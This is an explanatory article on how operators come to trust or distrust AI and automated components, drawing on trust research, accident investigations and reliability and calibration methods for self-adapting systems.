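# Calibrating operators' trust in AI components and keeping self-adapting systems within safety and policy limits

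## The operator, the AI component and the limits on it

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. Researchers first studied it in autopilots, ships' navigation systems and industrial process controllers. It now also concerns systems with an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a planner, a classifier or a controller. The operator is the person who uses or supervises that component while it runs, or who can override it. Examples include the driver of a car that steers itself on the motorway and a technician who approves an inspection drone's routes.

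An AI component can change after it enters service, because its maker retrains it or it adjusts itself to new conditions. What an operator learned about its weak points last month may then be out of date. Engineers therefore put limits on such systems. A limit is a safety, security or policy condition that the system must satisfy however it adapts. For example, limits may govern how close a drone may come to a live conductor, which computers may receive its images, and over whose land it may fly. Anyone who integrates the component still needs to know what an operator can safely count on when its behaviour changes but its limits do not.

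### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the definition of trust most often used in this field. Trust is the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to a bad one. Both conditions matter because an operator who could instantly verify every output would not need trust, and misplaced trust would do no harm if wrong outputs had no consequences.

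Earlier writers had described trust as an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See distinguished these with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the action the operator takes, whether accepting the component's output, checking it, overriding it or switching the component off. An operator may trust a component and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect what they do, however much they trust the component.

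A component's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs and keeps to its limits in given conditions. The conditions matter because a planner may be excellent in still air and poor in wind. Engineers state the range of situations in which they have shown a component to work, called its operating conditions.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness across conditions. Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration, in their narrower sense, is the correspondence between the level of trust and the capability of the automation. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment. Average trust is a weak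 test of calibration because an operator who holds a steady, middling level of trust may be right on average and still trust too much in wind and too little in calm.

Over-reliance means following the component when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Older work calls them misuse and disuse.

A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 shows how a driver can rely too heavily on automation. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph at night in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. It hit a Honda that had stopped in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. Moments earlier, the car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes and missed the Honda. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026),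 by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported that, according to the car's data, neither the Ford driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. The NTSB found that the Ford driver was distracted by the infotainment screen and relied too heavily on the automation. It also judged that the Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle when the Ford was travelling at highway speed in the dark. The Honda's driver was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed to the crash.

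Under-reliance on a warning system contributed to a crash that killed 45 people on 9 May 2012, when a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight struck Mount Salak in Indonesia. The aircraft's terrain-warning system first sounded 38 seconds before impact, but the captain inhibited it because he believed its alerts were erroneous, FlightGlobal reported. According to The Moscow Times' *Crew Blamed for Superjet Crash in Indonesia*, the crew suspected a fault in the database, and a simulation later showed that a response within 24 seconds of the first warning would have avoided the crash. Lacagnina (2013), in *Circle of Confusion*, also lists the crew's unfamiliarity with the nearby mountains and long conversations unrelated to the flight as causes. This kind of terrain-warning system is conventional automation with no learned part, but people make the same error with AI components.

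### Human–system integration

Individual mistakes don't fully explain either accident. The NTSB faulted the Ford driver but addressed its new recommendations to the manufacturer and federal agencies. Ford's driver-monitoring system reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road, so a driver could look at the screen many times in a row without getting an alert. Drivers could also turn off automatic emergency braking. These two design choices helped determine how much harm an inattentive driver could do.

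Human–system integration is the engineering discipline that makes such choices by treating people, technology, training and procedures as one system. *Human Systems Integration*, by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, traces it to the US Army's MANPRINT programme of 1986, a response to a series of projects that had put technology first and relied on training to deal with the human side. Those projects had led to equipment that was hard to use and maintain, high staffing and training costs, and a greater risk of catastrophic loss.

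The US defence department divides human systems integration into seven domains: manpower (how many people), personnel (which aptitudes they need), training, human factors engineering, safety and occupational health, force protection and survivability, and habitability. Organisations often confuse human factors engineering, which designs displays and controls to suit human senses and minds, with the whole discipline. The integrator makes trade-offs between the domains. A clearer display may reduce the training an operator needs, and a component that needs constant checking may require a second operator. DoW's *Human Systems Integration*, the department's page on the subject, requires this planning to begin early in a programme, when such trade-offs can still be made.

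The discipline also changes what counts as performance. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of an air-defence radar, whose measure of effectiveness is the probability of a positive detection. That probability depends on both the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify the target. A project that improved the resolution but never tested the operator would have examined only one of these factors. Similarly, an AI component's accuracy on a test set is one factor in how well the operator and component perform together.

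### Where the problem was posed

The pairing of operators' trust with limits on adaptive AI comes from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US defence research centre that draws on more than 20 universities. Its *Research Roadmaps 2019-2020* (2020) set out the capabilities its researchers thought the field would need. The AI page, which SERC updated in 2021, has an entry called "Calibrating Trust", described in full as "AI systems that self-adapt while maintaining rigorous safety, security, and policy constraints."

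This description of trust is odd because it describes a property of the machine and mentions no human. Later versions separated calibrating trust from self-adaptation. *SE in the Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (McDermott, 2025) presents the 2023 roadmap, in which calibrating trust remains as its own item. The wording about self-adaptation, now extended to "changing operational boundaries", has moved to an item called AI resilience. *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap* (McDermott, 2024) keeps that arrangement and widens the label to flexibility and resilience.

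It makes sense to treat trust calibration and limits separately, because either can fail alone. A component may stay within every limit while its operator accepts bad advice from it, and an operator with well-calibrated trust may supervise a component that breaks a limit faster than anyone can react. But the original entry had a reason to combine them. Operators can only calibrate their trust against something that stays the same long enough for them to learn it, and the limits may be the part of a changing system that stays the same.

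In 2021–22, a committee of the US National Academies studied how people and AI work together, for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its report, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), adopted Lee and See's definition of trust but questioned how much calibration achieves. Experiments had given conflicting results, and the committee concluded that calibrated trust alone does not guarantee that operator and AI perform well together. One reason is that the operator and the component may tend to fail on the same cases. It then matters little which of them decides, so even perfectly calibrated trust brings little benefit. The committee also noted that relying on a component that does a task worse than the operator can be sensible if it frees the operator's attention for something more important. Whether calibrated trust improves joint decisions therefore depends on the task. The report predates the AI agents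 of the past few years and is now mainly of historical interest, but neither argument depends on the technology of its time.

The research agenda remains open. Themes at SERC's September 2025 workshop, which drew more than 250 people, included designs that preserve human judgement and formal qualification for adaptive agents, with simulated sensor failures to establish their operational limits before deployment. These themes are taken from the summary of key points in SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026). Google's Gemini tools partly generated that summary, so it is better evidence of what was discussed than of agreement among participants. *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration* (Bank, Herber and Bradley, 2026) reviewed a decade of work on AI and systems engineering and still found five critical research gaps.

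### Fixed, batch-updated and adapting systems

How much an operator's experience is worth depends on how the system changes.

Developers train and test some AI components, then freeze them. What an operator learns about a frozen component stays true of it, but it can still become less trustworthy, because the conditions it works in may come to differ from its training data. The National Academies report calls this concept drift. For example, a frozen obstacle detector trained on summer images may become less reliable in winter, when the landscape looks different.

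Other components receive updates in batches. The developer gathers new data, trains a new version and installs it, perhaps every week or every quarter. Between updates the component behaves like a fixed one. After each update, some of what the operator knows about the component may be out of date, and the operator cannot tell from experience which part. The advantage of batch updates is that somebody can test the new version before release and tell the operator what has changed.

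A self-adapting system changes its own parameters, plans, tools or code while it operates. The label applies to the whole system, so a robot that revises its own plans is self-adapting even if its camera software does not change. These changes may have no release date and leave no time for testing, and a test result describes the system only as it was when tested. The people who set its limits therefore have to account for behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

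SERC's 2021 page describes a related progression in three "waves": AI whose decisions are transparent to developers and users, then systems that learn but remain robust and predictable, then systems that learn dynamically from their environments. These waves are stages of research, whereas the kinds of system above can all be in service at once, sometimes in the same vehicle.

### How self-adapting software works

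The standard design for self-adapting software is the monitor–analyse–plan–execute loop, usually shortened to MAPE-K, where K is the knowledge all the steps share. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Ali, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fundamental framework for robots that adapt. A warehouse robot that drives onto a wet floor can illustrate the steps.

1. **Monitor.** The software collects readings from the robot's sensors and from its own components. Here it records how fast the wheels turn and how far the robot moves.
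2. **Analyse.** It compares the readings with what its models predict and determines whether the situation calls for a change. The robot is covering less ground than its wheel speed implies, so the wheels are slipping.
3. **Plan.** It selects a change that should restore the robot's goals, such as a lower top speed and a longer braking distance.
4. **Execute.** It applies the new settings to the running robot. Monitoring continues, and the next readings reveal whether the change worked.

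The shared knowledge holds the models, the goals and what the system has recorded about its surroundings. If the stored model of the floor is wrong, the system can adapt badly even when each step runs as designed.

Errors can enter at every step. The analysis may miss a real problem or trigger an unnecessary change, the plan may not suit the situation, and the software may apply a good plan incorrectly. Ali and colleagues therefore call for tests of each step and of the whole loop. Developers increasingly put learned models inside the loop too, which makes adaptation less predictable. A recent extension, MAPLE-K, adds verification that an adaptation is legitimate.

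Ali and colleagues note that there is no standard or formal account of what it means for a system to adopt the MAPE-K design, so a supplier's assurance that a product uses the loop gives an integrator little to check. They also list human involvement as an open problem. In many robotic applications a person must guide or approve an adaptation, and nobody has settled how to arrange this without overloading the person or delaying the robot. Where approval would come too late, the protective layer, a separate and simpler mechanism, can block an action before it breaks a limit.

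### An invented example: the inspection drone

Suppose an electricity company inspects its power lines with a drone. This example and all its numbers are invented. A learned route planner proposes the flight one segment at a time, and one operator either accepts each segment or replans it by hand. The company retrains the planner every week, so the planner is a batch-updated component. The limits on the drone, such as its minimum distance from the conductors, stay the same from week to week.

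Accepting a bad segment carries a penalty of 20 units for damage, repeat flights and lost time. Replanning carries a penalty of 1 unit for the operator's time, whether or not the planner's proposal was good. Accepting a good segment carries no penalty, and every segment planned by hand counts as good in the example.

| Wind | Share of segments | How often the planner is right |
|---|---|---|
| Calm air | two thirds | 98% |
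| Gusts | one third | 74% |

The percentages measure the planner's trustworthiness in each condition. Trust is what the operator expects of the planner before choosing to accept or replan, and reliance is the choice itself. The operator's expectation may not differ between calm air and gusts as much as the planner's record does. The percentages also describe only one version of the planner, and the next retraining may change either of them without changing what the operator sees on the screen.

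## How operators come to trust or distrust automation

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable from the GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot did not detect the switch and no longer corrected for wind and current, so the ship drifted slowly off its track. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

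The GPS receiver chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters on its screen. It was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installers had not connected an external alarm. The officers knew what the symbols meant but did not notice them, although they read coordinates off the same screen every hour to plot the ship's position on a chart. This plotting copied the GPS position onto paper without checking it. A separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, was working throughout, but nobody carefully compared its position with the GPS position. The officers relied instead on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable came loose, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading sensors, so they always agreed.

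On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, but it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. After the second officer took over the watch, lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout later reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged this report and the one about the lights, but did not act on either.

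The NTSB wrote that the crew had failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, about the whole time from departure to grounding. It explained that the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers may have stopped seeing any need for a second source. The console map was also very convincing because it showed the ship exactly where it was supposed to be.

### What trust rests on

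Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. For the inspection drone's route planner, performance is its record of good and bad segments, process is the way it allows for wind, and purpose is the inspection of power lines.

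Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these bases, but it can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. It also suffers when the bases conflict, for example when a component's behavior doesn't fit its stated purpose. The bases don't have to develop in a fixed order. Operators often receive a description of a system before they use it, so they may trust its purpose first and learn about its performance later.

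The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had plenty of evidence of how well their navigation system performed but understood much less about how it worked. The ship's owner had not bought the manufacturer's training, and the second officer had learned the system from manuals and supervised practice, mostly in routine conditions. He could not learn from years of accurate positions how the equipment would behave without satellite signals.

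Retraining can change a component's performance and process but usually not its purpose, so an operator who trusts the component only because of its past performance has the most to relearn.

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review divides trust by its source. Dispositional trust is what a person brings to any automation, situational trust depends on the current circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, describe these as the preceding, live and cumulative contributions to trust.

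People's general disposition to trust automation predicts how much they trust a system at first. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to rate their inclination to trust automation from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 8.4 percentage points higher. Disposition should matter less as people gain experience, and a trusting disposition is not the same as gullibility. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, while low scorers caught 19%. They suggest, as a question for research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

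The situational layer predicts that an operator will treat the same component differently as risk and workload change, even if the component's performance stays the same. The learned layer predicts that trust will follow what the operator observes. Most recent experiments examine how closely it does so.

### Learning to read a confidence score

Many AI components give a confidence score with each output, and these scores are often too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's choice of the most numerous colour and its confidence score, and judged whether the choice was right. They were shown the answer immediately after each judgement.

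The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking more closely at the animation did not help. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so always accepting or always rejecting its answer would score about 50%. Participants could do better only by learning what the confidence score meant, and an ideal judge could have reached 97%.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. The standard version was usually right when its confidence score was above 50%. The overconfident version was usually right only when its score was above 75%, and the underconfident version was usually right whenever its score was above 25%. In the reversed version, a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong.

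| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for a score that was consistently too high or too low, and ended up doing as well as those with the standard AI. With the reversed score, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Participants counted as failing if their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%.

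Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two equations. The first describes how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into a perceived chance that it is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Both sides use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. The equation is a straight line on this scale. Its intercept, b, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate at every level of confidence. Its slope, w, is the weight the person gives to the score. A negative w means the person's estimate falls as the confidence score rises.

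The second equation describes learning from an outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = g − v, and both parameters move in proportion to it:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, determine how far one outcome moves each parameter. They take different values after correct and incorrect answers.

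This example uses the average starting values across the experiment, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and the learning rates fitted to the overconfident condition after a wrong answer, α_b = 0.46 and α_w = 0.05. Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong.

1. The person's estimate in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a probability of 89%.
2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19.
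4. The weight on confidence falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
5. The next time the AI reports 90%, the estimate is 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49 in log-odds, or 82%.

The mistake also lowers the person's estimate from 65% to 55% for cases where the AI reports 50% confidence. If the AI had been right instead, the estimate at 90% confidence would have risen only from 89% to 92% under the fitted rates. Part of this imbalance arises because a success the person already expected produces only a small prediction error.

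The fitted learning rates also varied with the AI's bias. Baseline trust changed more after wrong answers when the AI was overconfident and more after right answers when it was underconfident, so people learned most from the outcomes that exposed the bias.

In the reversed condition, successful learners ended with a strongly negative slope, averaging −2.15. The others averaged 0.01, so on the whole they stopped using the confidence score but did not learn to read it in reverse. After a wrong answer, the successful learners changed the weight they gave to confidence about 30 times as fast as the others did.

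The model matched participants' choices on 75% of trials, which is good for such a simple model. But the experiment made learning easy, because the AI's bias never changed, the score separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and feedback was immediate. The drone operator has none of these advantages. The operator may not learn that a segment was bad until somebody reviews the images, and replanning a segment by hand gives no evidence about whether the planner's version would have worked. An update may also change what the score means.

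### When feedback changes little

Biswas and colleagues gave their 240 participants less informative experience. The participants used one simulated AI for ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI was right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. In every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, learned whether the AI was right, and estimated its chance of being right next time.

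The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct size for each change in belief based on how firmly the person already holds that belief. Suppose an operator believes a component is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in seven cases out of ten. One failure makes that seven out of eleven, so the estimate should fall to 64%. Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have, which would leave this operator at 67%.

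They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, even though the AI's accuracy at the two tasks was unrelated. The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because someone who knows that one system does both tasks has some reason to expect similar quality. The carryover still matters to anyone who installs a component with several functions, because its success at one may lead operators to trust it more than they should at another.

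These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. In a model that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, belief 10 points higher raised the odds by about a fifth, and self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about a seventh.

The average of half the correct change is misleading because it combines many reports that did not change with fewer that changed by roughly the right amount. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. When reports did change, they moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. The 95% figure excludes cases in which people should have changed their reports but did not, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly. People were more likely to change their reports after larger surprises.

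Some of the unchanged reports may be due to rounding, since a person whose estimate slips from 70% to 68% may leave the slider where it is. Rounding and a real failure to learn look the same in the data. But participants whose reports never moved finished with estimates about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, even though they had seen equally surprising feedback. The link to reliance is less clear. Reports changed about as often after people let the AI answer as after they answered themselves, and the analysis did not test whether a change in belief led to a change in reliance. For an integrator, showing operators each outcome may not be enough to change what they expect.

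People may also assign credit and blame unevenly when an AI corrects someone else's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI caught it, either automatically or because the adviser had asked it to check. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser and willingness to return, but the AI's corrections did not raise trust in the AI. Whether the AI stepped in automatically or at the adviser's request made no detectable difference.

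The AI in this experiment was always right, so opinions of it had little room to vary, and the study was too small to rule out modest effects. Participants also received advice rather than operating the AI. If operators react the same way, an operator who sees a protective layer correct a planner may lose trust in the planner without gaining trust in the layer.

### Complacency and rejection

Complacency is the drop in checking that often follows a long run of good performance. Lee and See describe how it can sustain itself. Operators monitor highly trusted automation less often, so they miss some of its faults, and their trust keeps growing. In calm air, the drone's planner makes one bad proposal in 50. An operator who checks every segment will find nothing wrong 49 times for each error, and the checks will very likely become quicker and less careful.

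The manufacturer of the *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the equipment. The NTSB identified what researchers call a primary/backup inversion, in which people stop watching the main indicator and wait for the backup alarm. It had seen the same pattern in a Northwest Airlines crash near Detroit in 1987, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves.

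The officers' average level of trust was reasonable, because the GPS was nearly always right, but they did not adjust that trust when the receiver's state changed. To prevent complacency, an integrator therefore has to make such changes obvious and cannot simply tell operators to trust the system less. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them and automatic comparison of independent position sources.

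People who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it after a visible error, and false alarms can have the same effect. In the experiments Lee and See reviewed, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually once the fault was gone. When the fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Understanding a fault can therefore restore some trust even if nobody fixes it.

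Trust often did not recover fully, and one likely reason is that operators who stop using automation no longer see evidence that could change their minds. An operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller cannot see that it now works properly. This lack of evidence can also turn small differences in trust between people into large ones. A slightly more trusting operator tries the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while a slightly less trusting colleague stays with manual control and learns nothing new about the automation.

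People underreact to feedback, yet they also abandon automation after a few errors. Biswas and colleagues cite evidence of this "algorithm aversion", in which visible errors reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. Two things probably explain why people do both. Most feedback is unsurprising and doesn't change beliefs, while a glaring error is surprising enough to change them. Reliance is also often a yes-or-no choice, so a small fall in trust can be enough to make an operator switch to manual control.

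Operators' trust may also depend on how mature they think a system is. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They thought they might still trust such a teammate after it acted unethically, but would probably lose trust in a mature one that did the same. The teammates were imagined, and pilots might react differently to a real failure.

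### Whether distrust spreads from one unit to another

Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe two theories of how one machine's failure affects an operator's trust in the others under their supervision. Under component-specific trust, people judge each unit by its own record, while under system-wide trust, one unit's errors reduce trust in all of them. A 2009 study by Keller and Rice supported the second theory, finding that errors by unreliable components lowered people's trust in reliable ones. Researchers call this the contagion effect or the pull-down effect.

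In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Mator and other colleagues tested the pull-down effect on professionals. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, each time with four drones (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). In four of the missions, one drone made errors. According to Mator and Piper, the error was a lag in formation that corrected itself, and pilots had 20 seconds to report it before a controller told them. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack a ground target.

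The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, but it did add to their mental workload. The researchers also gave some drones a different name and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would stop distrust from spreading. This had no significant effect on trust.

The study involved only thirteen pilots and a mild fault, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons himself told Dolan that the result needs replication. Other recent work suggests the opposite. Biswas and colleagues describe one study in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones, and another in which people generalised from one AI's harmful behaviour to all AI systems more readily than from one person's behaviour to other people.

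When one unit fails, whether operators should also distrust the others depends on the cause of the fault. A damaged propeller on one drone is little evidence about the rest. But if every drone runs the same version of a learned planner, a planning error by one is good evidence about them all, and an operator who blames only that drone is making a mistake. To respond sensibly, operators need to be told which parts the units share.

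### From the laboratory to professional operators

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Participants in the confidence experiment spent about nine minutes on it and earned one cent for each correct answer. Professionals have training, real responsibility and often years with similar equipment, which can change the results. Lee and See cite a comparison in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, presumably because they were used to it.

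The flight-test study by Wang and colleagues shows how trust may vary in real work. It used a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself while a pilot supervised from the cockpit or the ground. The tests produced about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023. Three engineers and two pilots from the tests later watched recordings and rated how much they had trusted the system at each point, from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust they would have needed to leave it in control.

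The level of trust pilots needed changed more from phase to phase than their actual trust did. The level needed was low during taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest on landing. At take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the autopilot. In cruise, where the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots, trust rose slowly. These patterns fit the situational and learned layers of trust in Hoff and Bashir's account. Pilots also sometimes took over during taxiing although they saw little risk, but they did so out of impatience, because the system drove more gently than they would have, and not out of distrust.

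The 200 hours describe the aircraft's behaviour, while the evidence about trust comes from five people's memories, prompted by video. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, the company that was developing the system. The authors say such models cannot yet predict trust numerically. The study offers useful ideas about what to measure, but it cannot confirm any effect found in the laboratory.

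The evidence that laboratory findings apply to professionals is therefore stronger for some findings than for others. The *Royal Majesty* case leaves little doubt that trained officers can become complacent. The fighter pilots may have been better than laboratory participants at limiting their distrust to the unit that deserved it, although the evidence is slight. No comparable study shows how quickly professionals learn from months of sparse and delayed feedback. Professionals also do not always trust automation more when they know it performs better than they do. In some of the flight tests, the aircraft had to pitch and roll in a rapid, rollercoaster-like pattern so that engineers could measure its response. The pilots knew that the automation could control these movements more finely than they could, but they still accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the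 automation was.

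## Establishing when the component deserves to be relied on

Operators can match their trust to a component's reliability only if somebody has measured it. Reliability here means the share of cases the component gets right under stated conditions. Measuring it requires listing the operating conditions, estimating reliability separately in each, stating how uncertain each estimate is, and recording where there is no evidence.

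### A record for each condition

Listing the conditions is fairly easy for a conventional aircraft. DoD (2025), the US defence department's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, describes the usual performance envelope as a range of altitudes, cruising speeds and weather. Performance changes smoothly within that range, except for abrupt changes that physics predicts, such as those near the speed of sound. Most learned components have no comparable theory. Their failures can be scattered through the tested range, so engineers who assume that a component behaves similarly between two tested points tend to overestimate how predictable it is. The guidebook therefore calls for testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately and to search actively for failures between the planned test points. Scattered failures are also hard to describe concisely to an operator, so any usable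 list of conditions will be a simplification.

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets high-level objectives but gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's operation into defined conditions for its learned component.

A component's average accuracy can hide large differences between locations. *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) magazine, describes a competition in which six university teams had to guide troops through a simulated minefield using mine detectors they could not retrain. For the first phase, the organisers supplied made-up accuracy figures for the AI detector at 100 locations. The figures average 82%, but no location has an accuracy between 73% and 94%, and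 at the worst locations the detector is right 56% of the time. A commander who knew only the average would trust the detector too little at 58 locations and too much at the other 42.

For the inspection drone, suppose that engineers review 300 of the route planner's proposals:

| Condition | Segments reviewed | Planner right | Reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 200 | 196 | 98% | 95.0% to 99.5% |
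| Gusts | 100 | 74 | 74% | 64% to 82% |
| Freezing rain | 0 | – | No evidence | – |

The intervals come from a standard method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. Without the last row, an operator might assume that the overall figure also applies in freezing rain. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) keeps a similar record on a much finer scale. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and separates those that contain data from those that don't. Most empty cells will stay empty because they correspond to images that could never occur. But freezing rain can occur, so the company needs to either test the planner in it or tell operators to replan by hand.

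Overall reliability depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the component. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) weights the failure rate in each cell by how often that cell occurs in use. For the drone, two thirds of 2% plus one third of 26% gives a failure rate of 10%, or a reliability of 90%. In a windier month, with half the segments in gusts, reliability would fall to 86% even though the planner had not changed.

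### Calibrated confidence scores

A component's confidence scores do not replace this record. A score is statistically calibrated if it matches how often the component is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This is a property of the component and is distinct from the operator's calibrated trust. It also describes groups of answers, as Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, and guarantees nothing about any single one.

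The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose the planner reported only two levels of confidence for the 300 segments above:

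| Planner's confidence | Right, all segments | Right in calm air | Right in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 192 of 200 (96%) | 148 of 150 (99%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| 78% | 78 of 100 (78%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Over all segments, confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is 0, even though the score is miscalibrated in both kinds of weather. For the gusty segments alone, the ECE is ½ × |0.88 − 0.96| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.78| = 0.13. In calm air it is about 0.07, because the planner is more reliable there than its scores suggest.

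ECE also depends on how engineers choose the bins, and Brom and Weigang note that it comes out too high when the bins contain few answers. A low ECE does not guarantee that a score is useful. A planner that was right 90% of the time and reported 90% for every segment would have an ECE of 0, but its score would not help the operator choose between segments.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyze the subgroup problem theoretically. They sort cases into groups and call a predictor calibrated with respect to that grouping if its stated probability matches the average outcome within each group. If all cases are in one group, the predictor only has to get the overall average right. As the groups become smaller, it has to come closer to the true probability for each case.

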